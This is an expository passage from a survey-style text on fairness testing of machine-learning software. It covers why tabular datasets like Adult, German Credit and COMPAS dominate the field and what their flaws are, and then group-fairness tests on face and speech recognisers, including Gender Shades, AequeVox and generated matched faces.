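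The choice of search terms can change other results too. Du and Chen searched for the phrases "fairness testing" and "fairness model testing" together with "software engineering", and excluded case studies and empirical papers. They found individual fairness at least three times as common as group fairness, whereas Chen and colleagues, with a broader search, found the two equally common. The difference is consistent with Du and Chen's narrower search favoring papers on testing tools, most of which target individual fairness.

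All of these surveys found that tabular data is prominent in research on software fairness. The 79% figure is the most useful for a software engineer because Chen and colleagues separated the venues and counted data types directly. But it is based on fewer than 50 papers, the newest from spring 2023.

### What has changed since 2023

Research on fairness testing has since expanded to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and generate text in response to a prompt. Some of the researchers who surveyed the 100 papers also wrote *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (2024). *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines small language models that look up documents before they answer, and tests them for bias by slightly changing the input.

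*GenFair* (2025) adapts established testing methods to the same kind of software. It sorts possible inputs into classes and draws test cases from each, tries values at the edges of those classes, and alters existing cases to make new ones. It aims to expose bias against people with particular combinations of attributes, such as older women.

GenFair uses metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. One example is the causal test of a loan program, which changes only the applicant's sex. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this method, cites several other fairness tests for language models and a 2024 paper on text-to-image models. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* also compares responses to altered inputs,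 and cites earlier work on bias in language models that recruit software developers from their GitHub profiles. These comparisons are closer to individual fairness than to group fairness, so more research of this kind does not necessarily mean more group tests on text.

These examples show that the field has broadened, but not by how much. No published survey appears to give the shares of tabular, text and image data among fairness-testing papers from 2024 to 2026. There also seems to be no such count for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

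Counts of search results are an unreliable measure of how much research exists on each data type. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal* (2024) reports a Google Scholar search from July 2024 that returned 538,000 results on fairness and bias in large language models, about 16 times the 33,400 for large multimodal models, which handle several types of data. When the search covered only 2014 to 2024, the counts fell to 19,300 and 17,200, which are nearly equal. Large language models hardly existed before 2014, so most of the gap in the first search cannot reflect real research on them.

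Even a proper count would need clear categories, because the type of model does not determine the type of data. A tester can rewrite a row of German Credit as a sentence and ask a language model whether the applicant is a good credit risk. The model reads text, but the information still comes from a table. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models classify tabular data. Chen and colleagues sorted papers by the data that a program takes as input, so a paper on a text-to-image model would count as text, even though the tester has to examine images.

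Research on tabular data has also continued. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) presents a collection of 44 tabular datasets for fairness research and describes the classification of tabular data as prominent in the field. The collection is limited to tabular data by design, so it is a sign of continued interest but can't show how much interest there is.

In Chen and colleagues' 2023 collection, 11 more papers without tabular data would have brought the tabular share across all fields below half, if no new tabular papers had appeared. In software-engineering venues, it would have taken about 29. Researchers have published so much on language models since then that the narrow majority across all fields has probably disappeared. The majority in software engineering is more durable. At least 51% of the papers that Nepomuceno and Petrillo had collected by September 2025 still used tabular data, but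 that figure covers all the years in their collection, so the share could have fallen recently. It is unknown whether most new software-engineering papers on fairness testing still use tabular data.

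## Why tabular data came first, and what the standard datasets can show

Survey counts of papers that use tabular data do not explain why researchers chose it. Researchers give some of the reasons in their papers. Other explanations are inferences from how fairness tests work, or from the order in which laws, datasets and tools appeared.

### A column the tester can edit

A table of personal records often already has a column for the protected attribute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, found protected attributes and their possible values easy to obtain from tabular data when they built the search tool ADF. To make ADF work on text, they had to list the relevant terms by hand, including 160 values for "country". This extra work helps explain why text came later, but they considered it a manageable, one-time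 job, so it isn't a reason to keep avoiding text.

Columns recording sensitive attributes also influenced which tables researchers picked. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the first use of Adult in a fairness paper to 2009 and reports that researchers chose it partly for its sensitive attributes.

Changing the attribute takes one edit. Suppose a bank keeps records with columns like those in Adult, and one applicant is a 41-year-old married salesman:

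| | Sex | Age | Marital status | Relationship | Occupation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Male | 41 | Married | Husband | Sales | 40 |
| Edited | Female | 41 | Married | Husband | Sales | 40 |

The two records make a pair for the causal test. Zhang and colleagues also argue that tables are easier to edit than text because the columns of most tables are relatively independent. A tool can change one value and leave the rest alone, while a word in a sentence depends on the words around it. But ease of editing can only explain why tests of individual fairness use tabular data, since group tests need no edits.

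Software can test thousands of applicants by changing a protected attribute, such as sex, and checking whether the decision changes. Themis picks the applicants at random. Aequitas, which Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay published in 2018, also starts at random, but then searches for more cases among applicants similar to those whose decisions changed, as *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes. If a 41-year-old got a loan as a man but not as a woman, Aequitas might next try a 42-year-old who works the same hours.

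ADF steers the search with the network's gradient. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has three inputs, the last of which is the protected attribute:

1. ADF starts from the record [0, 1, 0] and flips the last value, which gives [0, 1, 1]. If the two decisions differ, it has found a case of discrimination.
2. If they match, ADF calculates the gradient. The first input affects the output along two paths through the network, so its gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45.
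3. This is larger than the second input's gradient, so ADF raises the first input by one, which gives [1, 1, 0]. It flips the last value again and continues until the decisions differ or time runs out.
4. Around each case it has found, ADF makes small changes that should leave the decisions as they are, and so collects similar cases.

On three tabular datasets, ADF found on average about 25 times as many discriminatory cases as Aequitas. Retraining the networks on these cases reduced discrimination by 57%. Researchers have kept refining the search, and *Fairness Invariants* (2026) cites several successors, including NeuronFair and MAFT.

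### When the edited applicant is implausible

The edited record in the table lists a woman as a husband. Chen and colleagues list this kind of problem as a weakness of causal fairness, which does not account for links between the protected attribute and other columns. Under counterfactual fairness, a related definition, the tester also changes whatever the protected attribute causes, but has to know what those effects are.

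An implausible edit can cause a false alarm or, more worryingly, hide real discrimination. A network trained on almost no female husbands may respond erratically to one, and the tester will then record discrimination that no real applicant would meet. Discrimination can go undetected if a program ignores the sex column but rejects anyone listed as "wife". Changing a husband's sex to female leaves "husband" in place, so both versions get the loan and the program passes the test, even though it rejects every married woman who applies.

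The tester can change "husband" to "wife" as well, but it is hard to decide which other values to change. Women in the data may also work fewer hours on average. If the tester lowers the hours too and the program refuses the loan, the shorter hours may have caused the refusal.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, tackled a related fault, which is that search tools invent unrealistic people, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan. Their method, LIMI, uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce artificial records that the other cannot tell from real ones. The generator turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into a record. LIMI produces many records, notes which of them the program under test approves, and fits a straight boundary between the approved and refused lists:

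*w* · *z* + *b* = 0

Here *w* and *b* are numbers that LIMI learns. LIMI then moves new random lists onto the boundary in a single step, tries one more point on each side, and converts all of them into records of realistic borderline applicants.

Compared with six earlier methods, LIMI found 9.4 times as many discriminatory cases on average and worked 8.7 times as fast. Its records were also about 20% closer to the real data. Retraining on its cases improved group fairness by about 10% on SPD and 28% on AOD. But LIMI makes only the original record in each pair realistic. The second is still a copy with only the protected attribute changed, so changing the sex in a husband's record still produces a woman listed as a husband.

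RULER, a 2022 method that *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) cites, repairs a neural network by adversarial training, which means training it on inputs altered to provoke mistakes. This doesn't establish how realistic the altered applicant records need to be.

Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, deal with the linked columns directly. Their method starts by measuring how much each column reveals about the protected attribute, using mutual information:

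*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) ln [*p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum covers every combination of values in columns *A* and *B*, and *p* is the share of records with those values. The result is zero if the columns are independent. If a dataset had equal numbers of men and women, and a person's sex could always be determined from another column, the result would be ln 2, or 0.69. In Adult, the result for the sex and relationship columns is 0.27.

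If no column scores above 0.1, TabChange flips only the attribute. Otherwise it trains one network to compress each record into a code and a second to predict the person's sex from that code. The first network learns to make the second's predictions fail by leaving out information about sex. A third network then rebuilds the record from the code and the new sex, which should turn "husband" into "wife" and leave unrelated columns unchanged.

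Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods on seven datasets. They counted how often each method produced a record that followed the patterns in the data and was closer to the original than the other methods' records. TabChange had the highest rate in eight of the 11 tests that changed a single attribute. When the attribute was sex in the Adult dataset, TabChange succeeded for 64% of people, compared with 33% and 5% for the other methods.

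However, in five of the eight wins TabChange had only flipped the attribute. Where it used its networks, it won three tests and lost three. One of the losses was on census data, where it succeeded for 1.5% of people and a competitor for 97%. The check for linked columns also seems too weak. On German Credit it found no strong link and recommended a simple flip, but more than half of the flipped records broke patterns in the data. The experiments measured only how plausible the records were, so they do not show that a fairness test using TabChange would find more real bugs or raise fewer false alarms.

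### Clear outcomes and existing law

A loan program outputs a decision with a clear favourable outcome, which most group fairness measures need. This probably attracted researchers, though this is an inference. It is also only a partial explanation, because the label in the Adult dataset records what somebody earned rather than a decision.

Even where there is a decision, some researchers have misidentified the favourable outcome. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, report that some papers treat a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer because the dataset codes it as "positive". Other papers count "granted bail" as good for the defendant, although many defendants who are granted bail cannot afford it and so stay in jail.

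The influence of discrimination law is also inferred, though the timing fits. American law already covered hiring and lending when machine-learning researchers took up fairness around 2008. It gave them a list of protected attributes and, in the four-fifths rule, a numerical threshold. But the law cannot explain why Adult became the most popular dataset, because no law regulates predicting whether a census respondent earns more than $50,000.

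### Why researchers kept the same datasets

Two of the standard tabular datasets were available long before the field existed. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection started in 1987, had German Credit by 1994 and Adult by 1996. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the standard datasets gained their position through early and influential work, such as a 2008 paper that used German Credit, the 2009 paper that used Adult, and ProPublica's 2016 article on COMPAS.

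AIF360 may have strengthened the habit, but it cannot have started it, because it appeared ten years after the first of these papers. Ding and colleagues note that both AIF360 and Fairlearn offer Adult as one of a few standard examples, but how much this affected researchers' choices is a guess.

The best-documented reason why testing stayed concentrated on tabular data is the pressure to compare new methods with old ones. Bao and colleagues describe how, once an influential paper uses a dataset, later papers must use it too, since reviewers may reject work that leaves it out. Researchers therefore have a reason to repeat even a flawed experiment. For example, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the main criticisms of COMPAS but still uses the data, because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes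 Adult, COMPAS and a corrected version of German Credit as a de facto benchmark, despite their known problems.

Fabris and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in 558 fairness papers from machine-learning conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. They found 226 datasets, more than 100 of which were used only once. Nepomuceno and Petrillo reviewed 95 papers on software fairness and found the same three datasets were the most used.

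| Dataset | Machine-learning papers | Software-fairness papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 of 558 (21%) | 48 of 95 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 of 558 (15%) | 30 of 95 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 of 558 (6%) | 37 of 95 (39%) |

The two collections cover different years and were compiled under different rules, but the difference for German Credit is too large to dismiss. Software researchers rely on this dataset of 1,000 people much more than machine-learning researchers, who use it only occasionally.

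Published accounts partly support the view that researchers chose tabular data for convenience. Bao and colleagues describe researchers adding experiments in the week or less they have to answer reviewers, which favours any free dataset about people that includes demographic labels. We can also safely infer that small tables need little computing. Du and Chen could study 10,800 combinations of dataset, tool, measure and training condition, and repeat each experiment 30 times. Few university groups would have the computing resources to do that with large image models.

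### What is wrong with the three favourites

| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | American census survey, March 1994 | A regional bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Broward County, Florida, defendants scored in 2013–2014 |
| People | 48,842 | 1,000 | 6,172 in a widely used version |
| Task | Predict income above $50,000 | Predict who paid every instalment on time | Predict a new arrest within two years |
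| Main fault | An arbitrary and unusually high threshold | A wrong code table that hides the borrower's sex | Labels and sampling that distort reoffending |

Of the standard datasets, Adult has the best source data. Trained interviewers collected it, the people surveyed consented, and the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the American population. But about 7% of the records have missing values, people tend to under-report their income in such surveys, and the data are more than 30 years old.

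The worst problem is the $50,000 income threshold. Ding and colleagues calculate that 76% of Americans earned less than this in 1994, as did 88% of Black Americans and 89% of women. A program that predicted a low income for every woman would be right about nine times in ten. An ordinary logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91% for Black people and 93% for women. A tester who compared only accuracy might conclude that the model served women especially well, when most of them were easy to classify as low earners.

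German Credit records real loans, so it leaves out everyone the bank refused, and its compilers deliberately included extra bad borrowers. A program that does well on it has therefore not been tested on the full range of applicants.

The sex data in German Credit is unreliable because of an error in the original documentation's code table. According to Fabris and colleagues, one code covers both single men and women who were married, separated or divorced, but the documentation listed it as women only. Verma and Rubin's example of Alice, a married 22-year-old, has that code, so the applicant may have been a single man. The documentation also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. Ulrike Grömping published corrections in 2019, and a repaired version called South German Credit is available, but no correction can recover the missing information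 about sex.

COMPAS is the most recent of the three datasets, and its subject matters most. But ProPublica assembled it to investigate one risk-scoring tool, not to test fairness methods in general. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept defendants with a new arrest even if their follow-up was shorter than two years, while requiring two years of follow-up for those without one.

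Suppose 100 defendants have a full two years of records and 40 of them are arrested again. Another 20 entered the data late, and five of these already have a new arrest. Keeping the five and dropping the other 15 gives 45 people arrested again out of 105, or 43%, compared with 40% among those with full records.

Bao and colleagues describe further problems with COMPAS that better data processing cannot fix. Whether someone is arrested again depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the person does. Courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release, so the labels also depend on earlier bail decisions. Race often comes from an officer's report, and one study found such reports inconsistent for every group except people recorded as Black. Bao and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using COMPAS as a general benchmark and use well-designed simulations if they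 only need to demonstrate a method.

### What changed with better census data

Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the original census records, which give each person's actual income, and varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. The size of the gaps between groups and the performance of methods for reducing them both changed considerably. Achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. A study that uses only the standard version of Adult can therefore underestimate how much accuracy would be lost with a threshold set at a more typical income.

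They also made new datasets from a larger census survey, covering income, employment, health insurance, housing moves and travel to work. The income dataset for 2018 includes 1.66 million people. With separate data for every state, they could check whether a result from one state held in another, and often it did not. One method, which achieves parity by giving each racial group its own cut-off, reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. A program that satisfied parity in the state where it was trained could also fail to satisfy it in another state.

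The national results were just as uneven. Without correction, the program predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for white people than for Black people. Separate cut-offs reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Learning fair representations, a 2013 method that helped make Adult popular, reduced the gap only to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 78.7%.

The age of the data mattered less than where it came from. When Ding and colleagues trained models on data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018, accuracy slipped but the gap between groups hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone using slightly old records, though four years is much shorter than the half-century since the German loans were made.

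More data did not remove the gaps either. In the rebuilt 1994 data, the true-positive rate was 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. In the 2018 data, which covered about 32 times as many people, the difference was 14.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was worth much less in 2018, but it provides no evidence that a larger dataset will make a program fair.

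### How far tabular results carry

Researchers have good reason to concentrate on tabular data. Decisions about loans, jobs and bail can change a person's life, and the legal duties around them are comparatively clear. The law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or race, and in the United States courts accept few reasons for holding a defendant before trial beyond preventing flight and violent crime. Ding and colleagues point out that many such decisions rely on administrative records, which fit naturally into tables. They also thought that tables had received too little attention in machine learning, where discussion of data had favoured images, speech and language.

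This justifies testing software that reads tables, but not every experiment on Adult, German Credit or COMPAS. A bank that tests its lending program on its own recent applicants knows what each column means and which decision it is checking, whereas a researcher who reduces the SPD on Adult has improved a prediction that no bank or employer needs. Even a fair prediction may not lead to a fair decision. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted chance of a new arrest for "high-risk" defendants ranged from 10% to 42% across scoring tools. Judges can also ignore the scores.

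The old tables are still useful for checking that a new tool runs or for reproducing an earlier result, but they are a poor basis for ranking tools. Du and Chen found that the ranking of Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG could change when they altered the neural network's settings or the bias in its training data. On measures of test thoroughness, Aequitas ranked first of the three on a diabetes dataset under ideal conditions, but last when the network was badly tuned. All 12 of their datasets were tables, so rankings can change even when the type of data stays the same.

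Some methods for testing fairness on tabular data also work on other kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues adapted ADF to text, where it found 2.7 times as many discriminatory cases as random changes did. Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI also performed well on images. Nepomuceno and Petrillo warn that an approach that works in one domain may not work in another, which is right about measured results but too pessimistic about methods. The definitions of group fairness carry over most easily, because they refer only to groups, outputs and labels, and not to the type of input.

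Explanations of why a gap exists are harder to transfer. Ding and colleagues cite IBM's report that a more diverse set of training photographs cut its facial-analysis errors for darker-skinned women tenfold. They argue that better data can, in principle, bring errors on such tasks close to zero for everyone, because the picture contains the right answer. By contrast, two loan applicants with identical records may behave differently, one repaying and the other losing a job and defaulting, so even the best possible program will make mistakes and the bank must consider which group bears them. A pedestrian in a clear street photograph is visible, so a detector that misses more people from one group is making errors it could have avoided.

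## Testing group fairness on images and speech

Chen and colleagues state in their survey that the usual definitions of fairness apply to many types of data, because a program can encode its inputs as vectors, or lists of numbers. For example, a colour photograph 128 pixels wide and 128 high becomes 49,152 numbers, which give the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel.

Group fairness measures do not depend on the form of the input, so they apply to images and speech as well as to tables, however the data is encoded. It is doubtful that tests of causal fairness also work on images and speech. In a table, a tester can change a person's sex and leave everything else the same, but no set of pixels in a photograph contains only that information, so a tester cannot change it alone.

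Perception systems, which interpret images, video or sound, are harder to test for two further reasons. Photographs and recordings seldom come labelled with the person's sex or race, and there may be no obvious favourable outcome. A gender classifier, for example, guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, and neither answer is a benefit like a loan. People want the right answer from it, so the tester can count a correct output as favourable, and SPD then becomes the difference in accuracy between the groups. For other systems, the favourable outcome depends on the use. A match from a face recogniser helps someone unlocking a phone but can harm someone whose face resembles a suspect's.

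### Finding out who belongs to which group

The most direct way to learn which groups people belong to is to ask them. The Artie Bias Corpus, a collection of English speech for testing recognisers, uses this method. According to FindBiometrics, a trade news site, it has 1,712 clips from speakers who reported their own age, gender and accent and consented to the use of that information. Self-reports record identity as the person understands it. But volunteers may not resemble the software's other users, and whoever keeps the data must store sensitive facts with a recording that could identify the speaker. The corpus's 17 accents, eight age ranges and three gender categories also make 408 combinations, which leaves an average of only about four clips for each.

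Testers who collect photographs from the web usually cannot ask the people in them which groups they belong to, so they rely on annotators. To test gender classifiers, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Three annotators labelled each person's gender and skin type. The gender labels were based on names and titles as well as the photograph, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because skin type varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify skin, and merged its six types into "lighter" and "darker". They concede that the scale is coarse, since three of its types can apply to people perceived as white.

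Annotators record how a person looks to others. This makes sense if the software responds to appearance, but appearance can differ from how the person identifies, and poor lighting can make skin look darker than it is. The people pictured have rarely agreed to let strangers record their apparent race or gender. Politicians are an easier case because they are public figures and their parliaments had published the portraits under permissive licences.

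The cheapest method is to have another program assign the labels, but the labels then contain that program's mistakes. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) describes a check on facial-hair labels from a combination of Microsoft and Amazon services. The services correctly labelled 81 of 100 clean-shaven Caucasian men, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men. Facial hair is not a protected attribute, but a program that labels gender or race can also make more mistakes for one group than another. Automatic labelling also creates sensitive information about people who never gave it and may not know that it exists.

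Wrong labels can do more than blur a result. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes on 100 women and 10 on 100 men, a gap of ten percentage points. If a labelling program assigns the wrong gender to a share *e* of each group at random, then for groups of equal size

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

With *e* at 20%, the measured gap is only six points. Suppose instead that the labelling program's mistakes are not random, and it labels as men exactly the 20 women the system gets wrong. The "women" are now 80 people with no errors, and the "men" are 120 people with 30 errors, so the test shows a 25-point gap in the wrong direction. This is a risk when the labelling program and the system under test learned from similar photographs, because they are likely to make mistakes on the same faces.

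### Comparing error rates

For Gender Shades, the best-known test of this kind, Buolamwini and Gebru built a new collection of face images because the existing ones contained too few dark-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a benchmark that the American government had released as geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. The new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains photos of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, 46.4% of whom have darker skin.

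"Gender Shades" tested three commercial gender classifiers, from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, on photos of faces and compared their error rates across four groups defined by skin tone and gender. All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

An overall error rate would have hidden much of this disparity. A classifier that misclassifies 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 8.0% on the parliamentary portraits, where darker-skinned women are 21.3% of the people. The same classifier would look excellent on IJB-A, where they are 4.4% of the people and its overall error rate would be 2.3%.

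In August 2018 a second audit tested the same three companies on the same portraits. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse. Their classifiers got 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women wrong, although their overall error rates were only 8.66% and 6.60%. This suggests that public naming prompted the improvements, though five companies are too few to be sure. The three companies also knew which benchmark the first audit had used, so the improvement may be smaller on other faces.

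For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, dropped and inserted, and *N* is the number of words the person said. If someone says "turn the heating off" and the recogniser writes "turn the eating off", the rate is 25%. The tester averages the rate over each group of speakers and compares the averages.

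Many studies have found that speech recognisers work better for some groups than others, but Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, object that the studies' methods are inconsistent. They compile best practices from research on machine learning, social science and speech, and apply them to the Fair-speech benchmark to show how ignoring them can produce false conclusions. They mainly recommend making the analysis as fine-grained as possible and accounting for every variable in the data.

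In an invented example, a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in quiet recordings and 20% in noisy ones, whoever is speaking. If 80% of the recordings from speakers with one accent are quiet, but only 40% from speakers with another, the average error rates are 8% and 14%. The gap comes from the recordings and would disappear if the tester compared quiet recordings with quiet ones and noisy with noisy. But it may be wrong to remove the gap, because if the second group really does use the recogniser in noisier places, those speakers get worse service, and a tester who adjusts for noise will miss it. It seems best to report the error rates both with and without the adjustment. Fine-grained analysis also needs a lot of speech, and the Artie corpus has only four clips per combination.

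Groups can also differ in the words they use. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, cites several studies of the habitual "be" in African American English, as in "she be working" (she usually works). A recogniser trained on few examples of this construction may misinterpret it even when it handles the pronunciation well. The survey also cites Project Euphonia, which had collected a million utterances of disordered speech by 2021. Disability is an obvious attribute to test in a speech recogniser, though it rarely appears in tests on tabular data.

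### Parity in robustness

A recogniser may serve two groups equally well in a quiet room and very unequally in a moving car. Parity in robustness requires that the same disturbance should not hurt one group more than another. The tester measures each group's error rate, disturbs every input in the same way, measures again and compares the increases:

gap in robustness = (*e*₀′ − *e*₀) − (*e*₁′ − *e*₁)

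Here *e*₀ and *e*₁ are the error rates of the two groups before the disturbance, and *e*₀′ and *e*₁′ are the rates after it. Suppose noise raises the error rate from 10% to 25% for non-native speakers and from 5% to 10% for native speakers. The increases are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 10 points. Under this oracle, the recogniser fails if the gap exceeds a threshold set by the tester.

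Rajan and colleagues automated the procedure for speech in *AequeVox* (2021). Their tool transforms each recording in eight ways that imitate everyday conditions, including adding noise, dropping parts of the signal, and filtering out high or low frequencies. It estimates errors from the disagreement between two recognisers, so it does not need correct transcripts. This saves a lot of work, but the tool misses any mistake that both recognisers make.

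The tests covered three commercial recognisers and four datasets. On average, non-native speakers of English had 109% more "errors" than native speakers, Nigerian speakers 157% more than speakers from the English Midlands, and women 529% more than men. These "errors" are violations of the fairness condition, meaning cases where one group's increase in recognition errors exceeded the other's by more than the threshold, so the figures do not mean that the recognisers misheard women six times as often as men. The samples were very small, with between four and 32 clips per dataset, so the direction of the results is more credible than their size. Rajan and colleagues checked that the disturbances were reasonable by asking human listeners to rate comprehensibility. The listeners gave 83% of them a score above seven out of ten, so the recognisers were mostly failing on speech that people could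 still follow.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar test that Pu and colleagues ran on deepfake detectors, which are programs that try to spot artificially generated faces. Pu and colleagues added eyeshadow, eyeliner, lipstick and blusher to the pictures, then compared how much the detectors' accuracy changed for men and for women. Changes near the lips had the greatest effect on fairness.

Testers should compare ordinary error rates as well as checking for parity in robustness. If noise raises one group's error rate from 5% to 10% and another's from 30% to 35%, the increases are equal and the recogniser passes the robustness test, although the second group has a much higher error rate with or without noise. A group can even do well on robustness because its error rate was already so high that noise could hardly raise it.

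### Generated and edited faces

Gender Shades showed that the classifiers misclassified darker-skinned women most often, but not why. Almost all the darker-skinned people in the collection were members of African parliaments, so their photos may also have differed from the others in hairstyle, facial structure, make-up or lighting. To isolate the effect of skin tone, a tester would ideally compare two pictures of the same face that differ in nothing else.

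Several research groups have tried to generate pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and Chen and colleagues describe three of these attempts. The groups used generative adversarial networks, as LIMI does for applicants' records. Denton and colleagues, for instance, looked for directions in which to shift the generator's random input numbers so that one attribute of a face changes. The tester then runs the causal test on the original and altered pictures.

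Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, object that generators do not change one attribute in isolation. The generators are trained on photographs of celebrities, in which attributes are correlated, so a generator used to darken the skin may also alter the hair or the face. The edit that produces a female "husband" in Adult has the opposite problem, because it changes too little.

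Muthukumar and colleagues avoided generators by editing the colours directly. Photographs can be stored as one channel for brightness and two for colour, and in their collection nearly all the variation in skin type was in the brightness channel. They therefore changed only the brightness of the skin. When they lightened the photographs of 212 dark-skinned women, the score from IBM's classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by less than 0.1 for 87% of them. With a slower method that produced more realistic results, the figure was 77%. They conclude that skin type alone has a minimal effect.

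The evidence for that conclusion is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Lightening the skin tone corrected the answer for only five or nine of the 212 women, depending on the method, but the classifier had misclassified only about 35 of them. The more realistic method, which corrected nine, therefore fixed roughly a quarter of the mistakes. Skin tone is clearly not the main cause, though it may be a minor one.

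Hair was the next suspect, because most of the misclassified women had short hair. The table gives the accuracy of IBM's classifier on women.

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

Short hair lowers the accuracy for both groups, and 72% of the darker-skinned women had it, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. But the classifiers are less accurate for darker-skinned women whether their hair is short or not. The gap remained when Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. One of these classifiers correctly classified 80% of lighter-skinned women and 66% of darker-skinned women. They suggest that the gap remains because lips, eyes and cheeks differ between ethnic groups, and because classifiers treat make-up as a sign that a face is a woman's.

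Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, returned to generators but did not trust them. Chen and colleagues class this work as a test of parity in robustness, with errors measured before and after a change. In fact it compares error rates across groups of matched faces, so it is closer to Gender Shades with artificial people. It has four steps:

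1. Annotators label 5,000 generated faces for attributes such as gender, skin colour, age and hair length. From these labels the researchers calculate which direction in the generator's numbers changes each attribute.
2. They adjust each direction so that moving along it affects the other attributes as little as possible. Before this adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
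3. They generate sets of eight matched faces, which combine two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. A thousand sets gave 8,000 faces.
4. Annotators label the new faces as well, and the researchers use what people saw instead of what the generator was meant to produce. If a face intended as a woman's looks like a man's, it counts as a man's.

Removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young left 5,335. The labelling took about half a million judgements at 1.2 cents each, or roughly $6,000, which a small company could afford.

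Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and tested both on portraits of parliamentarians and on the matched, generated faces. On the portraits, the classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect. Errors depended instead on gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age, and both classifiers misclassified women with short hair more often than women with long hair. The researchers infer that hair length probably explains the result on the portraits. An engineer who accepted this would add training pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race, not only of dark-skinned women.

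In both studies, skin tone mattered little by itself, but the results for hair differ, since removing it did not close the gap in the study by Muthukumar and colleagues. The matched faces cannot settle the question, because they keep the rest of the face constant while the skin darkens. If the true cause is the shape of the lips or cheeks, the test cannot detect it. The generator also tended to produce faces that looked Caucasian, and it made unrequested changes, such as adding beards to men with longer hair and earrings to dark-skinned women.

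The Gender Shades result still holds even if a classifier mistakes a dark-skinned woman for a man because of her haircut, since she is misclassified either way. Error rates on photographs of real people measure how well a system serves each group, and matched faces help engineers find what to fix. Balakrishnan and colleagues also value generated faces because they do not depict real people and so raise fewer privacy concerns. This advantage applies to the test set, but the generator was trained on real photographs from Flickr.

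For counterfactual fairness, matched faces are not enough, because a person who becomes older in a picture should probably also become greyer. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built a method called ImageCFGen to make such consequences part of the edit. The tester supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others, such as youth influencing grey hair. The edited picture is then

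*x*ᶜ = *G*(*E*(*x*, *a*), *a*ᶜ)

The network *E* compresses the picture *x*, with its attributes *a*, into a code for everything the attributes do not describe. The method changes the chosen attribute and updates any others that depend on it in the graph, which gives the new attributes *a*ᶜ. The generator *G* builds a new picture from the code and *a*ᶜ.

Dash and colleagues applied it to a classifier trained to label celebrities' faces as attractive or not. Their score is the share of faces whose label changed to "attractive" after the edit, minus the share whose label changed from "attractive" to "not attractive".

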